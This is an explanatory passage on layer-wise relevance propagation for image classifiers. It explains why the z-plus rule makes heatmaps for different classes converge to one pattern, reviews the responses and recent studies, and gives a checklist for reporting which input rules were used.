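Passing relevance down one layer with the z-plus rule amounts to multiplying it by a matrix without negative entries. Take two neurons in each layer, and let each one pass 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. Start with all the relevance on the left neuron for "cat" and all of it on the right neuron for "dog":

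| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

The difference shrinks by a factor of five per layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern. The choice of class can then change only the pattern's scale, and normalising the heatmap removes that difference.

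One way to test a rule is to put random relevances on the final layer of a network, propagate them down, and compare the results. In a small six-layer network, the median cosine similarity between the z-plus results was above 0.999999, where 1 means the same pattern. Heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 were practically identical. In 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri compared heatmaps for VGG-16's two highest-scoring classes on 50 photographs. The rank correlation was 1.00 for the z-plus rule and 0.76 for LRP-0.

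No input rule can undo this. For a given image, every input rule in this family multiplies the first-layer relevances by a fixed matrix $N$, which may depend on the pixels and weights but not on the class. If the relevances for two classes differ only by a factor $\lambda$, so do the heatmaps:

$$R^{\text{cat}} = \lambda R^{\text{dog}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N R^{\text{cat}} = \lambda\, N R^{\text{dog}}$$

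If the first-layer relevances for two classes are similar, the box, w-squared and flat rules can't enlarge the difference. Each rule divides relevance among the pixels in non-negative shares that add up to one, so the total absolute difference between the two heatmaps never exceeds that between the first-layer relevances. Sixt and colleagues point out that their theorem also covers the box and w-squared rules. The isolating test should therefore begin by comparing the two classes' saved relevances. If they are nearly proportional, the experiment can still compare input rules, but none of the heatmaps will show why the network scored one class higher than the other.

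Defenders of LRP have responded to criticism mainly with better combinations of rules and with experiments. Kohlbrenner and colleagues address the problem by using LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the fully connected layers. These rules allow negative relevance, which kept their cat and dog heatmaps distinct.

Sixt and colleagues tested this remedy and accepted only part of it. With the remedy, VGG-16's heatmaps changed when they randomised the network's weights, but mostly in the brightness of different regions. The detail within each region stayed much the same because the z-plus part of the network still converged. This result is awkward for an input rule, which controls that fine detail. The remedy did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer.

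Arras and colleagues replied in 2022 that explanations from deep Taylor decomposition do not suffer from these problems. Sixt and Landgraf repeated their study and said it illustrated how hard it is to evaluate explanations empirically. Sixt and colleagues themselves suggest that heatmaps of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans may still be useful, because local features are enough to predict the disease and the scans contain little conflicting evidence.

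### Recent tests and what to report

A search for tests from 2025 and 2026 that vary only the input rule found none. Recent studies change other things:

- *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) masks genes in order of relevance and uses the result to select the most faithful combination of rules for each architecture.
- *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* removes pixels from 1,000 ImageNet photographs for three networks. It varies the parameters β and γ of two rules, and finds that faithfulness deteriorates when β is too high or γ too low.
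- Gibaru and Nyiri compare rules that each run through the whole network.

None of these results can be credited to the input rule. Until someone tests the input rule in isolation, papers can at least state which rule they used. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) calls the rule for each layer a design choice that authors should justify. Beylier and colleagues name their first-layer rule separately from the others, and Pahde (2023) lists the rules for each type of layer in a table.

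*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist of ten items for any study that uses heatmaps or similar scores. It does not mention input rules by name, but four facts about them fit under its items:

| Fact | What to state | Checklist item |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The formula, and whether biases receive relevance | Reference point; mathematical properties |
| Limits | Both limits for each channel after preprocessing, and whether they are fixed or taken from each image | Reference point |
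| Number of layers | Every layer that uses the rule, with filter sizes and strides | Definition of a feature |
| Channel sum | Whether the colours are added with their signs or as absolute values, and any clipping or smoothing | Display |

The reference point needs more care than in most other methods. Integrated gradients can use a single reference image, such as a black one, whereas the box rule uses a different root point for each neuron. Specifying what the input is compared with therefore requires both the rule and its limits.

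How a program sums relevance over the colour channels can change the ranking of pixels. A pixel with relevances of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1 in its three channels has a total of 0.2, but 0.8 if the program adds absolute values. Sixt and colleagues note that absolute values are usual for gradient maps. In an LRP heatmap, adding absolute values breaks conservation whenever a pixel has both positive and negative relevance among its channels.

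The checklist also asks for a sanity check, such as randomising the network's weights, and for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. For a removal test, that should include the size of the removed blocks and what replaced them. The description of the heatmap itself can be short:

The first convolution uses the box rule, with limits of −2.12 to 2.25 for red, −2.04 to 2.43 for green and −1.80 to 2.64 for blue, and assigns no relevance to biases. All other convolutions use the z-plus rule, and the fully connected layers use LRP-ε. Relevance is added over the colours with signs kept and without smoothing.
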